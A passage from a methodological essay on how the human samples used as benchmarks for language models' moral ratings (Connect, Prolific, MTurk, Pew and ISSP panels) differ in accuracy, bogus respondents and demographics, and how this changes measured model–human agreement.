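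Across all 144 scenarios, the correlations with human ratings ranged from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. They were .97 to .98 on the original scenarios and .89 to .95 on the new ones. The root mean squared error was 0.75 points for Qwen, 1.0 for GPT-5, 1.17 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.39 for GPT-3.5, so Qwen's ratings were closer to the human ones than GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 had the highest correlation.

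To see how much of this error could be chance variation among raters, Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split the human raters in half. The two halves differed by an average of 0.23 points per scenario. If GPT-5's errors follow a bell curve, a typical error of 1.0 corresponds to an average miss of about 0.8 points, more than three times the difference between the halves. The study also found no significant tendency for GPT-5 to rate acts too high or too low. That test averages positive and negative errors, so it would miss the pattern Grizzard found, in which good acts are rated too good and bad acts too bad.

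The reply partly answers the rewording study. People found the 2025 rewordings more confusing than the new ones (2.70 against 1.58 on average) and disagreed more about how to rate them. The models' error was 1.08 points larger on the 2025 rewordings than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for disagreement among people reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% interval for that last figure is −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining difference and with one as large as before the adjustments. Dillion and colleagues also acknowledge that people may disagree because the act itself is contested, in which case adjusting for disagreement removes some real difficulty along with the noise.

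The new scenarios are better evidence for the models because people understood them and the correlations remained high. They show that models can follow sensible changes in moral meaning, but not that the models would match a different public equally well, since a correlation of .95 would remain high under most changes of sample.

### Connect workers and national probability samples

Dillion and colleagues call their 144-scenario dataset "U.S. nationally representative". Its 727 raters were workers on Connect, CloudResearch's crowdwork platform, and matched the American population on ethnicity, gender and age, which makes them a quota-matched sample in the terms used here. The article mentions no matching on education, religion, region or politics. In Pew's 2021 accuracy test, opt-in samples with quotas were about half as accurate as probability panels.

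For its international comparison, the same article uses a probability-based source, the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP). The ISSP asks the same questions in many countries. It requires a random sample of at least 1,000 adults in each and does not let interviewers replace people who refuse. Dillion and colleagues took 38 questions on family and gender roles from 32 countries and mainly analysed the 36 with fixed answer options. The data were released in August 2025, after the two models they tested had been trained, so neither model could have memorised them.

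The correlations were much lower here. Across countries and questions, GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the human averages at .60 and Llama 3.3's at .50. But Llama had the smaller typical error, 0.58 points against 0.66, which is another case where two models rank differently by correlation than by error.

The models, questions and tasks all differed between the two comparisons, so the fall from .97 to .60 can't be attributed to better sampling. The ISSP questions concerned family life and included nothing like a rescue or a massacre. The models gave their own moral ratings of the scenarios, but for the ISSP questions they estimated the average answer of the people surveyed. The .60 therefore measures how well GPT-4.1 predicted public opinion, not how closely its own answers would match it. The errors are also closer, relative to the length of the scale, than the correlations suggest.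 An error of 0.66 is about a sixth of the range of a five-point scale, a common format in such surveys, and GPT-5's error of 1.0 is an eighth of the range from −4 to 4.

The Connect data can support the claim that models rank coherent everyday acts much as these workers do. This probably holds for Americans in general, since people of most backgrounds would rank rescuing someone above injuring them. The data are weaker evidence of how Americans on average rate a contested act, or of what share condemn it. The ISSP samples are better evidence about a whole country's adults, although they too can have nonresponse bias and they cover only family and gender roles. They can also show that a model's accuracy varies by country, which a single American sample could not. For example, GPT-4.1 estimated answers from the United States better than those from most other countries, and did worst in Denmark,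 Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan.

No participant answered both sets of questions, so the study cannot show how much the Connect workers' views differ from the American public's. Giving the ISSP questions to a Connect sample and comparing the answers with the American ISSP data would measure that difference directly.

The word "representative" can describe either a random draw or a sample filled by quotas, so readers cannot tell from it how the researchers found their participants. For example, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) report "a representative sample of 299 U.S. adults" in the abstract of *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, which could mean either.

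### Who rated the moral foundations vignettes

How a human sample is labelled matters more when a study compares averages, as *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* did. It tested 21 models on 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short descriptions of acts that each violate one moral foundation or only break a convention. The vignettes were also one of the sources of the 464 scenarios. The study describes the human raters as a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models judged violations of care and fairness more severely than these raters did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, which the study interprets as a liberal slant.

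The psychologists who created the vignettes recruited 616 people in three waves from a national online panel through Qualtrics, a survey company. They accepted only people aged 18 to 40, the range in several earlier brain-imaging studies, and screened out those who failed an attention check. They aimed for equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each participant rated 14 to 16 vignettes, so about 30 people rated each one. A second study, with 510 people, used the same age limits and political balance.

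This is an opt-in sample whose quotas deliberately differ from the makeup of the population. Most American adults are over 40, but no one over 40 could take part, and weighting cannot make up for their missing answers. The even political split also differs from the American public, in which polls have usually found more conservatives than liberals.

In the second study, more conservative participants judged violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more severely, and physical harm and violations of liberty less severely. Having too many conservatives among the raters would therefore exaggerate how liberal the models are relative to the public, while having too many liberals would understate it. The even split probably includes too many liberals, so correcting it should slightly widen the gap between models and people.

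Correcting for the raters' political mix would make little difference. Ratings of liberty violations correlated at −.14 with conservatism. If the relation is linear, the liberal and conservative thirds differ by about a third of a standard deviation. Changing the mix from equal thirds to 25% liberals, 35% moderates and 40% conservatives would move the average by about 0.03 standard deviations. If the correlations for loyalty, authority and sanctity are of similar size, the political mix cannot account for much of the finding. The absence of older raters is a more serious problem. If older people judge disloyalty and disrespect more severely than younger people, as seems plausible, including them would also make the models look further from the public.

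The second study gives a stronger reason for caution about the word "liberal", because its ratings of fairness violations and emotional harm had no clear relation to political ideology. So a model that judges cheating more severely than the raters did is not giving a more liberal answer on these vignettes, even though moral foundations theory associates fairness with liberals. The model's lower ratings for loyalty, authority and sanctity are better evidence of a liberal tilt.

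*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found that as companies' models became larger and more capable, they generally gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. This trend does not depend on which people were surveyed, because subtracting the same human average from two models' ratings leaves the difference between the models unchanged. The further claim that newer models are moving away from Americans' values does depend on the sample, and the paper acknowledges that a single Qualtrics sample is a limited basis for conclusions about alignment.

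## Pew's 2021 accuracy test of six online samples

The Connect workers who rated Dillion and colleagues' scenarios and the people who rated the moral foundations vignettes both came from opt-in samples with quotas. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center compared the accuracy of three quota-matched opt-in samples with that of three probability panels. Pew runs one of those panels, but it published every sample's error on every question, so readers can check its calculations.

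### One questionnaire and 28 known figures

*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) describes how Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 in each of six samples. Three samples came from separate probability panels, all of which had recruited their members from random postal addresses. The other three were opt-in samples from suppliers that Pew did not name. Sample 1 came from a marketplace, which draws respondents from many separate panels. Sample 2 came from a single panel. About three fifths of sample 3 came from a single panel and the rest from three marketplaces. All three opt-in samples had quotas for age and gender combined, for race and ethnicity, and for education.

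Pew then weighted all six samples using its own panel's standard procedure, which adjusts for party, religion and volunteering as well as demographics. The errors below remained after this fairly thorough weighting.

Many questions had more than two possible answers, so Mercer and Lau averaged the errors across each question's answers. On smoking, for example, opt-in sample 1 had 10.8 points too many daily smokers, 3.9 too many occasional smokers, 3.9 too few former smokers and 9.7 too few people who had never smoked regularly. The average size of these four errors was 7.1 points, compared with 0.5 for probability panel 3. A sample's overall error is the average of these figures across all 28 questions.

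| Sample | Average error, in points | Questions with an error under 2 points | Questions with an error over 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability panel 1 | 2.3 | 15 | 2 |
| Probability panel 2 | 3.0 | 15 | 5 |
| Probability panel 3 | 2.5 | 14 | 2 |
| Opt-in sample 1 (marketplace) | 6.4 | 7 | 17 |
| Opt-in sample 2 (single panel) | 6.1 | 7 | 15 |
| Opt-in sample 3 (mixed) | 5.0 | 3 | 11 |

The probability panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Every panel was more accurate overall than every opt-in sample. The panels had the smaller average error on 24 of the 28 questions. The two kinds of sample tied on how people voted in the 2020 presidential election, with an average error of 1.2 points, and the opt-in samples did better on citizenship, COVID-19 vaccination and voter turnout. Turnout was the panels' worst result, with an average error of 8.2 points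 against 1.3 for the opt-in samples, because people who join survey panels are unusually likely to vote.

The opt-in samples' largest errors were on government benefits. They overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points, Social Security by 15, unemployment compensation by 10 and workers' compensation by 9. Without these four questions, the average error falls to about 2.3 points for the panels and 4.7 for the opt-in samples, so the opt-in error is still about double.

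Some of the known figures are doubtful. The one for food allergies dates from 2010, and all six samples exceeded it, so part of the measured error may be a real increase in allergies since then. All six samples also far exceeded Pew's first figure for retirement accounts, which came from a government survey. Pew replaced that figure after finding studies showing that the survey undercounts such accounts. Such faults affect both kinds of sample, so they cast more doubt on the exact size of the errors than on the comparison between them. Mercer and Lau also warn that different questions or weights could have changed the samples' relative accuracy.

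### Respondents who say yes to everything

The opt-in samples were much less accurate for some groups than for others. On the 25 questions for which Pew had figures by group, their average error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for both groups in the probability panels. For people aged 65 and over, the opt-in error was 2.6 points, nearly as low as the panels'. The high error for young adults is surprising, since they use the internet most and should be the easiest to recruit online.

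Mercer and Lau considered two explanations. Opt-in samples might attract unusually many young people who receive benefits, or respondents might be claiming benefits that they did not receive. According to government data, only 0.1% of adults received at least three of the four benefits in a year. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of respondents claimed to have done so, as did 15% to 18% of those who gave an age under 30. If all these respondents were telling the truth, as the first explanation assumes, people with at least three benefits would have to be 60 to 90 times as common in the opt-in samples as in the country.

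Pew also counted how often people said yes to 16 yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents said yes to ten or more. The share was 15% among those under 30 and 19% among Hispanic respondents. In the probability panels, the figures were 1% to 2%. Among opt-in respondents aged 65 and over, the share was less than 1%, which probably explains why the estimates for older people were so accurate.

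Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a later experiment, a February 2022 opt-in survey that asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost nobody has such a license, but 12% of respondents under 30 said they did. So did 24% of respondents who identified as Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else.

It is less certain why bogus respondents so often claim to be young or Hispanic. Many paid surveys begin by screening out people outside a target group, so someone who wants the reward may say yes to everything and claim whatever identity seems most in demand. The 2021 questionnaire also asked opt-in respondents to pick their year of birth from a menu that began with the most recent years, so claiming to be 25 took less scrolling than claiming to be 70. Mercer and Lau call these explanations speculative. They also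 stress that people who really are young or Hispanic are not less honest than others. Many of the false answers attributed to these groups probably come from people who do not belong to them.

The usual remedies worked poorly. The firm that ran the opt-in surveys had already removed 259 people, less than 2% of the opt-in respondents, for rushing, straight-lining or answering twice, but the 8% who said yes to nearly everything remained. Weighting cannot help much either, because it relies on the ages and ethnicities that people report.

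Bogus respondents explain only part of the opt-in error. People who say yes to everything would also say they had a job, yet the opt-in samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the past week by 12 points. They also overstated the share who were the only adult in their household by about 10 points and understated the share who were married by about 8. These errors suggest that opt-in samples include too many people who are out of work or live alone.

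### Why rare opinions are distorted most

Suppose a share b of the sample says yes to every question, and a share p of the honest respondents agrees with some statement. The poll will then report:

reported share = p + b × (1 − p)

The error is b × (1 − p), which is largest when hardly anyone really agrees. With 8% bogus respondents, true agreement of 1% appears as about 9%, 50% as 54%, and 90% as just under 91%.

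For example, in December 2023 *The Economist* published a survey by YouGov, a British company that polls its own opt-in panel, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". The finding spread widely. In January 2024 Pew put five of the poll's questions, with the same wording, to 5,140 members of its own panel. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed with the statement, the same as in every other age group. *The Economist* later added an editor's note about Pew's result to its article, *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth*.

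The formula gives a measured figure of 20% when the true figure is 3% and 17.5% of the young respondents say yes to everything. That share is close to the 15% of under-30s who said yes to ten or more questions in the 2021 test, although the samples came from different sources.

The abortion result in the same poll is harder to explain. In the YouGov sample, 48% of under-30s said that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's. If 17.5% of the young respondents were bogus and all of them chose a restrictive answer, the poll would have shown only about 36%. Perhaps more than 17.5% were bogus and not all of them agreed with the Holocaust statement, or perhaps the sincere young people on YouGov's panel were more conservative than those on Pew's. Chance may also have contributed. Pew attributes the differences to bogus respondents, but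 these causes can't be separated with only two polls. Pew's figure is probably closer to the truth, since three other probability surveys in 2023, one of them Pew's own, found that 26% to 28% of young adults opposed legal abortion.

Pew also criticised the Holocaust question because people who are unsure tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and because "myth" is ambiguous. Since both surveys used the same words, the wording alone cannot explain the difference between 20% and 3%.

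### From percentage points to alignment scores

On a question with two options, a sample error of 5.8 points can raise or lower a model's opinion alignment score by up to about 0.06, and an error of 2.6 points can change it by about 0.03. Those two errors are averages over questions with any number of options. On the 13 questions with only two options, the average errors were somewhat larger, at 7.1 points for the opt-in samples and 3.3 for the panels, which can change the score by about 0.07 and 0.03.

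The effect can also be larger when there are more options. Opt-in sample 1 had an average error of 7.1 points on smoking, but if the four answers are ordered from daily smoking to never, its distribution differs from the true one by enough to change a score by about 0.12. The choice of sample matters even more for comparisons with particular groups. On a two-option question, the average errors for adults under 30 would change a score by 0.11 in an opt-in sample and by 0.04 in a probability panel. A researcher who compared a model with young Americans on the Holocaust statement, treating it as agree or not, could get scores that differ by 0.17 depending on which of the two polls supplied the answers.

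These conversions assume that samples are as inaccurate on moral questions as on factual ones, which nobody has shown. In an earlier test, *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (2016), Pew Research Center warned that many of the known figures available for checking samples are only weakly related to political attitudes.

Of the 28 questions in the 2021 test, the one on presidential vote choice is probably the closest to an opinion question, and the opt-in samples did as well as the panels on it. This is mildly reassuring, but Pew had weighted all six samples by party, which largely determines how Americans vote. Weighting by party would improve accuracy less on moral questions that divide people within each party, such as whether to report a relative's crime.

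Bogus respondents are a more direct reason to expect errors in moral data. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, found that these respondents can shift approval ratings in opt-in polls by several percentage points, so they affect questions of opinion as well as fact. The direction of the error depends on the wording. Suppose 52% of honest respondents consider an act acceptable and 8% of the sample says yes to everything. If the question is whether the act is acceptable, about 56% will say yes. If the question is whether it is wrong, about 52% will say yes, and 48% will seem to accept it. The two wordings would give opposite majority labels even though honest respondents held the same views in both cases. Careless answers are harder to recognise on rating scales, such as the one from −4 to 4 in Dillion and colleagues' study,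 because the scales have no "yes" option.

### The case for better opt-in samples

In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that Pew's test should not be used to judge opt-in samples in general. They disclose that they work for Verasight, which sells both opt-in and probability-based samples. Two of Pew's three opt-in samples relied on marketplaces, where buyers often cannot tell who recruited the respondents. All three used simple quotas, although survey researchers have known of better methods since at least 2007. One is sample matching, in which a company picks panel members to resemble each person in a high-quality random sample. Enns and Marshall conclude that results from three samples that "do not follow best practices" are weak evidence about samples that do.

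Pew's earlier work supports part of this argument. In the 2016 test, respondents in nine opt-in samples from eight suppliers answered the same questionnaire, and Pew compared the results with 20 known figures. The average errors ranged from 5.8 to 10.1 points. The least accurate samples tended to be balanced only on gender, age and region, while the best were also balanced on characteristics such as education and income. Pew's own panel came fifth of ten, behind four opt-in samples. Pew called its conclusions about method preliminary because the samples differed in many ways at once. Opt-in suppliers can improve their samples, just as Pew later changed how it recruited and weighted its panel. The 2021 test was partly a check on Pew's changes.

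More elaborate matching has a drawback for research on values, which the 2016 study also points out. The most accurate opt-in sample had been adjusted for party and ideology, among other things. When a supplier fixes the share of conservatives in advance, the survey no longer measures that share, and the chosen share partly determines the answers to any moral question on which conservatives and liberals differ. This makes the sample more accurate if the supplier's target is right, but any error in the target carries over into the results.

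The 2021 data give little support to Enns and Marshall's point about marketplaces. The single-panel sample had an average error of 6.1 points, hardly better than the marketplace sample's 6.4, and the mixed sample did best, at 5.0. Three samples are too few to settle the matter, and newer evidence favours Enns and Marshall. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a conference talk otherwise critical of opt-in surveys, Langer (2026) cites a 2026 study in which panels that recruit their own members gave better data than marketplaces on nearly every measure.

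A polling company that owns its panel can still collect bad data. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, calls YouGov, the source of the Holocaust poll, one of the better companies that use opt-in samples. Sides argues that one failure on a sensitive question in a small subgroup does not discredit opt-in polls in general. But YouGov has since had a similar failure in Britain. Its 2024 survey for the Bible Society showed monthly church attendance rising from 8% to 12% in six years, with a notable increase among young people. In 2026 YouGov announced that some of the groups the survey had emphasised contained fraudulent respondents, and that it had not applied some of its checks properly. A survey based on random sampling had found no such increase among young adults. Churchgoing Christians made up 8% of its 18- to 34-year-olds in 2018 and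 6% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*

Enns and Marshall rely heavily on election polls, though they also point to the very low response rates of probability surveys. They report that all 81 probability samples in a set of 355 surveys before the 2020 election overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote, and that opt-in polls were more accurate on average. In 2024, probability samples were 0.9 points more accurate overall, but opt-in samples were 1 point more accurate among organisations that disclose their methods. These results are evidence against the claim that probability samples are always more accurate. They are weaker evidence about moral questions, because the opt-in samples in Pew's test also got the presidential vote nearly right but overstated the share of people on food stamps by 16 points.

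Researchers at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, make the opposite case. They too have a commercial interest, since NORC sells access to its own probability panel, AmeriSpeak. Dutwin (2025), in *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels*, accepts that opt-in samples often come close to national figures but argues that they fail for young, Black and Hispanic adults. The main evidence is Pew's 2016 test, in which the opt-in estimates for Hispanic adults were off by an average of 15.1 points. That test was nine years old by 2025, but the 2021 results also support the argument for young and Hispanic adults.

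Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) go further in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*. They warn about answers written by AI, and they write that probability methods are "consistently more accurate" and that their errors are "measurable, bounded, and understood". That description of the errors holds for chance variation but not for nonresponse bias. In 2021, three probability panels overstated turnout by about 8 points, far more than chance would produce in samples of 5,000.

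"Consistently" is also too strong for the research that Bilgen and Dutwin cite. *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2020), which Dutwin co-wrote, lists 25 studies that compared both kinds of sample with outside figures. For simple percentages and averages, 17 of the studies found probability samples more accurate and 8 did not. Most of the studies that tried weighting the opt-in samples found that weighting did not remove enough of the error.

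This review includes an analysis of twelve British polls from before the 2015 general election, so Enns and Marshall are not quite right that its data end in 2012, which is their reason for dismissing it as outdated. That analysis found that opt-in sampling was the most likely main cause of the polls' failure. Langer also lists studies from 2025 and 2026 that favour probability samples, including one that found far fewer inattentive respondents in probability panels. But Enns and Marshall are right that such averages describe a changing industry and are a poor guide to any particular supplier.

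The evidence supports preferring a probability panel as the reference sample when the question concerns young people, Hispanic Americans or an opinion that few people hold. When a study of the general public already has an opt-in sample, the supplier's past accuracy against known figures is more informative than the fact that the sample is opt-in. Pew's test cannot show how accurate Prolific or Connect is, because Pew did not name its suppliers.

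## One questionnaire on nine opt-in platforms

For *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave one questionnaire to 13,053 people from nine sources between June 2022 and November 2023. Unlike Pew, they named their opt-in suppliers, which include the platforms that supply most of the human ratings in research on language models.

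### The nine sources and how they were scored

Unlike crowdwork sites, panel companies invite their existing members to a particular study, as Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*. Stagnaro and colleagues used two panel sources: Lucid (a marketplace) and Forthright (a single company's panel). They used Prolific and Connect both with and without national quotas. The other sources were open MTurk (with no outside screening), CR Toolkit (CloudResearch's filtered selection of MTurk workers) and a source labelled CRSTAL.

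The questionnaire contained seven attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should get right. Cohen and colleagues, for example, asked people to pick the odd number from three numbers, or the picture of a cat. Stagnaro and colleagues measured effort with a separate task and honesty by asking participants directly. They also recorded who rushed and who dropped out, and combined all these measures into an index of response validity. The honesty question is probably the weakest part of the index, because people who answer a survey dishonestly can also answer that question dishonestly.

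Stagnaro and colleagues measured how closely each sample resembled the population by comparing it with the 2020 American National Election Study (ANES), a long-running academic survey that selects adults at random. They added up the demographic gaps between the two, ignoring their direction. If the ANES had 50% women and 35% graduates, and a sample had 55% women and 50% graduates, the total gap would be 5 + 15, or 20 points. They did the same for attitudes, overall and within each party.

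The ANES is a survey too, so it can have nonresponse bias. It was also two to three years old when the nine samples were collected, so some of the gaps in attitudes may reflect real changes of opinion. Both problems affect the comparisons with all nine samples, so they matter less for ranking the sources than for judging how far any one source is from the public.

### Representative samples with less careful answers

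Response validity was high on Connect and Prolific, with or without quotas, and on CRSTAL. It was intermediate on Forthright and CR Toolkit, and lowest on Lucid and open MTurk. The platforms ranked quite differently on resemblance to the population, with Lucid and Forthright closest to the ANES.

Lucid and Forthright also came closest on attitudes. This is more informative than their demographic match, because a supplier that fills quotas for age and race will match the population on both. In its 2016 test, Pew Research Center found that a sample's demographic make-up before weighting did not strongly predict its accuracy. All nine samples were further from the ANES among Republicans than among other respondents, and further off on gun control than on other issues.

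Stagnaro and colleagues describe a trade-off in which samples with quotas are more representative, but their participants are often less careful. The quotas probably don't cause the carelessness, since Prolific and Connect stayed in the top group when quotas were added. The researchers suggest mobile phones as a plausible cause. About 70% of participants on Lucid and Forthright answered on a phone, compared with fewer than 10% on the other platforms. Banning phones might improve the answers, but it would also exclude many of the people who make these two samples resemble the country.

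Experience may also matter, since people who take many studies gave more careful answers and were concentrated in the less representative samples. Cohen and colleagues, who used six platforms in 2021, found that panel members did worse than crowdworkers on tests of vocabulary, memory, processing speed and sustained attention, even after adjustment for education. Some apparent carelessness on panels may therefore come from people who find questionnaires harder, and a sample of the public should include them.

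Open MTurk performed poorly on nearly every measure, and Stagnaro and colleagues advise against using it. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) likewise found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch passed more attention checks than those from MTurk, the Qualtrics panels or a student pool.

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, used a simpler test. He gave people on Connect, Prolific and MTurk 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the answers to each pair should be negatively correlated. Random clicking brings the correlation towards zero, and agreeing with everything can make it positive. A CloudResearch marketing page, *Independent Research Finds Connect Data Quality to Be Best in Class*, quotes an article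 in *Science* reporting that Kay got much better data from Connect than from MTurk for the same pay.

MTurk has closed, so the advice now matters mainly for judging existing data. Social Chemistry 101 screened its workers, so the advice applies less to it than to datasets that took anyone willing to do the task. Those unscreened datasets deserve particular suspicion if they were collected after mid-2018, when, according to Cohen and colleagues, researchers began to notice many more poor answers on MTurk.

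### What two early attention checks can do

Stagnaro and colleagues also found that removing people who failed two simple attention checks at the start of the survey raised the average validity index from .771 to .822. If the index has a maximum of 1, that closes a little over a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. The least careful samples improved the most. Some of the increase may be automatic, because the index includes attention checks.

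A stricter filter could make a sample less representative by removing people who read slowly or are answering on a phone with children in the room. Filtering on one or two checks did not make the samples appreciably less representative. With more checks, representativeness fell most on Lucid. Researchers who want a broad reference sample should therefore use a couple of easy checks rather than all seven.

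A speaker at the National Academies (2024) said that attention checks still miss many bogus respondents, and that questions requiring a written answer are more reliable but take more work. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting in two stages. Researchers first run a short study with a broad sample, then invite only those who answered it well to the main study. This should produce careful answers, but it filters people more heavily than two attention checks do, so a study of public morality would need to check who was lost between the stages.

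### Two experiments with different results across samples

The questionnaire included two well-known experiments. One compares support for government spending on "welfare" with support for spending on "the poor". Americans usually favour helping the poor much more than welfare, although the policies are largely the same. In the other, people choose between two responses to a deadly disease, one with a certain outcome and one that is a gamble. They tend to choose the certain option when the text describes the outcomes as lives saved, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths.

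Both effects appeared in all nine samples. The effect in the disease experiment was similar for different kinds of people. The effect of the word "welfare" differed by party, race and age, but Stagnaro and colleagues detected these differences only in the more representative samples.

Weighting restored the average effect of the wording, even on open MTurk, but not the differences between groups, because weights don't change the answers within each group. If Republicans on a crowdwork site react to the word "welfare" much as Democrats there do, counting each Republican twice will not reproduce the reaction of Republicans elsewhere.

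Some of the missing differences may have existed but been too hard to detect. The samples averaged about 1,450 people, and a sample with few Republicans or few older people gives only a rough estimate of how those groups react. Weighting makes such estimates noisier. The results show that a researcher who looks for group differences on a crowdwork site may miss ones that exist in the country, but they don't prove that crowdworkers of different parties react alike.

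A similar pattern appeared outside the experiments. In the more representative samples, Black participants leaned towards liberal views and the Democratic party, and men supported Donald Trump more than women did, as in the country at large. These relationships were missing in the less representative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues suspect that some participants misreported who they were. Crowdworkers of all backgrounds may also really resemble one another politically, because the same kinds of people join these sites. Misreporting would be worse for research on values, because a study comparing a model with Black Americans would then be using answers from people who aren't Black.

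Moral questions can resemble either experiment. If people of all backgrounds react to a dilemma the same way, almost any sample of attentive people will show the reaction. If the reaction depends on politics, race or age, the sample needs to contain typical members of each group.

### Age, education, religion and ideology

The most direct recent evidence on who answers moral questions on Prolific comes from *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, a survey of Americans about the moral status of AI systems. It sampled 1,510 people through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option in November and December 2024, and 1,099 through Ipsos and other panel companies. The second sample, called Ipsos below, had quotas for age, sex, region, race, education and income. Both samples are opt-in, so comparing them shows how the two suppliers differ but not which one is right.

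| Characteristic | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 37% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 18% |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 6% | 47% |
| Catholic | 19% | 28% |
| Protestant | 32% | 32% |
| Average ideology (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 |
| Has had a conversation with an AI or robot | 64% | 29% |

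The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, as its quotas required. The differences were large where Prolific had no quota. Its participants were better educated but poorer, more liberal, and far more used to talking to AI. Their experience with AI matters for comparisons with language models because frequent chatbot users may have picked up some of the chatbots' phrasing or opinions.

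The Prolific sample also had more people without a religion, 36% compared with 22% in the Ipsos sample. The Ipsos figure leaves out atheists, because the researchers listed only groups that made up at least about 5% of a sample. The real gap is probably between 9 and 14 points, depending on how many atheists the Ipsos sample contained. That is still enough to affect answers to questions about sex, drugs, abortion or the end of life, on which religious and non-religious people often disagree.

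Crowdwork sites also have few very old people. Cohen and colleagues asked CR Toolkit for 40 people aged 71 or older and had to lower the minimum age to 65 to fill the last 15 places. In their final data, 3 of 573 crowdworkers were 80 or older, compared with 94 of 1,185 panel members. The researchers had requested fewer people of that age from the crowdwork sites because those sites had fewer of them.

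The make-up of a pool can change quickly too. In July 2021 a blogger whose audience was mostly young women recommended Prolific as a way to make money, and the influx distorted samples drawn from the site. A description of Prolific users is therefore reliable only for around the time when researchers collected the data.

Researchers have disagreed about how much of the difference between crowdworkers and the public is due to characteristics like these. In *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples* (2016), Levay, Freese and Druckman compared MTurk workers with the 2012 ANES. The two groups differed in many ways, including politically, but most of the political differences shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for easily measured characteristics. They concluded that MTurk workers did not differ fundamentally from other Americans in ways that researchers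 could not measure.

The Prolific data from 2024 are less encouraging. The Prolific and Ipsos samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions after weighting to the census. With more than a thousand people in each sample, even small differences can be significant, but some were not small. In the Ipsos sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% in the Prolific sample. That gap could change a model's opinion alignment score by 0.09. Differences in characteristics such as age, income, politics and experience with AI accounted for only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern for AI.

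Prolific may not be the cause of the rest of that gap. The Ipsos sample scored higher on all six of the survey's indices, from moral concern for AI to the feeling that AI is a threat, which could also happen if more people in that sample agree with whatever they read. Stagnaro and colleagues also found more careful answers on Prolific than on the panel sources they tested.

### Liberals and conservatives on MTurk

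Weighting by ideology would correct crowdwork samples if their only problem were too many liberals, but it would not be enough if those liberals also differed from liberals elsewhere. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values affect their beliefs, argued that MTurk workers respond differently from members of the public with the same stated politics. On this view, researchers should not use MTurk for such questions, however cheap it is.

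In *Are Samples Drawn from Mechanical Turk Valid for Research on Political Ideology?*, Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner (2015) compared how personality and values related to political ideology in a large MTurk sample and two national samples. The traits and values that separated liberals from conservatives in the national samples also separated them on MTurk, with only minor differences in the size of the effects. The one notable exception was that liberals on MTurk held more characteristically liberal values and attitudes than liberals in the national samples.

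This is good evidence that researchers could use MTurk to find out which values divide the two sides. It is less reassuring about using MTurk to estimate how many people hold a view. In an invented example, 70% of liberals in the country and 80% of liberals on MTurk consider an act acceptable, as do 40% of everyone else in both groups. If a quarter of the country but half of the MTurk sample is liberal, 47.5% of the country and 60% of the sample consider the act acceptable.

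- In the country, 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 40 = 47.5% accept the act.
- In the MTurk sample, 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60% accept it.
- After weighting by ideology, the MTurk figure is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50%.

Weighting removes most of the error, and the remaining 2.5 points come entirely from the difference among liberals. If a model were compared only with liberals on MTurk, the full 10-point difference would remain, because weighting corrects only the mix of groups. Clifford and colleagues' data are also more than ten years old, so they may not describe liberals on Prolific or Connect today.

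### How random answers change an average

Careless participants affect an item mean in a predictable way if they choose at random. On a scale from −4 to 4, random answers average 0. If a share b of the sample answers at random and the careful participants' average is m, the item mean will be about:

item mean = (1 − b) × m

Random answers move every average towards the middle of the scale, and they move the most extreme averages furthest. Suppose 20% of the sample answers at random, and two models rate the same four acts.

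| Act | Careful participants | Whole sample | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a neighbour | −3.5 | −2.8 | −3.5 | −2.8 |
| Breaking a small promise | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Lending someone an umbrella | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Rescuing a child | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

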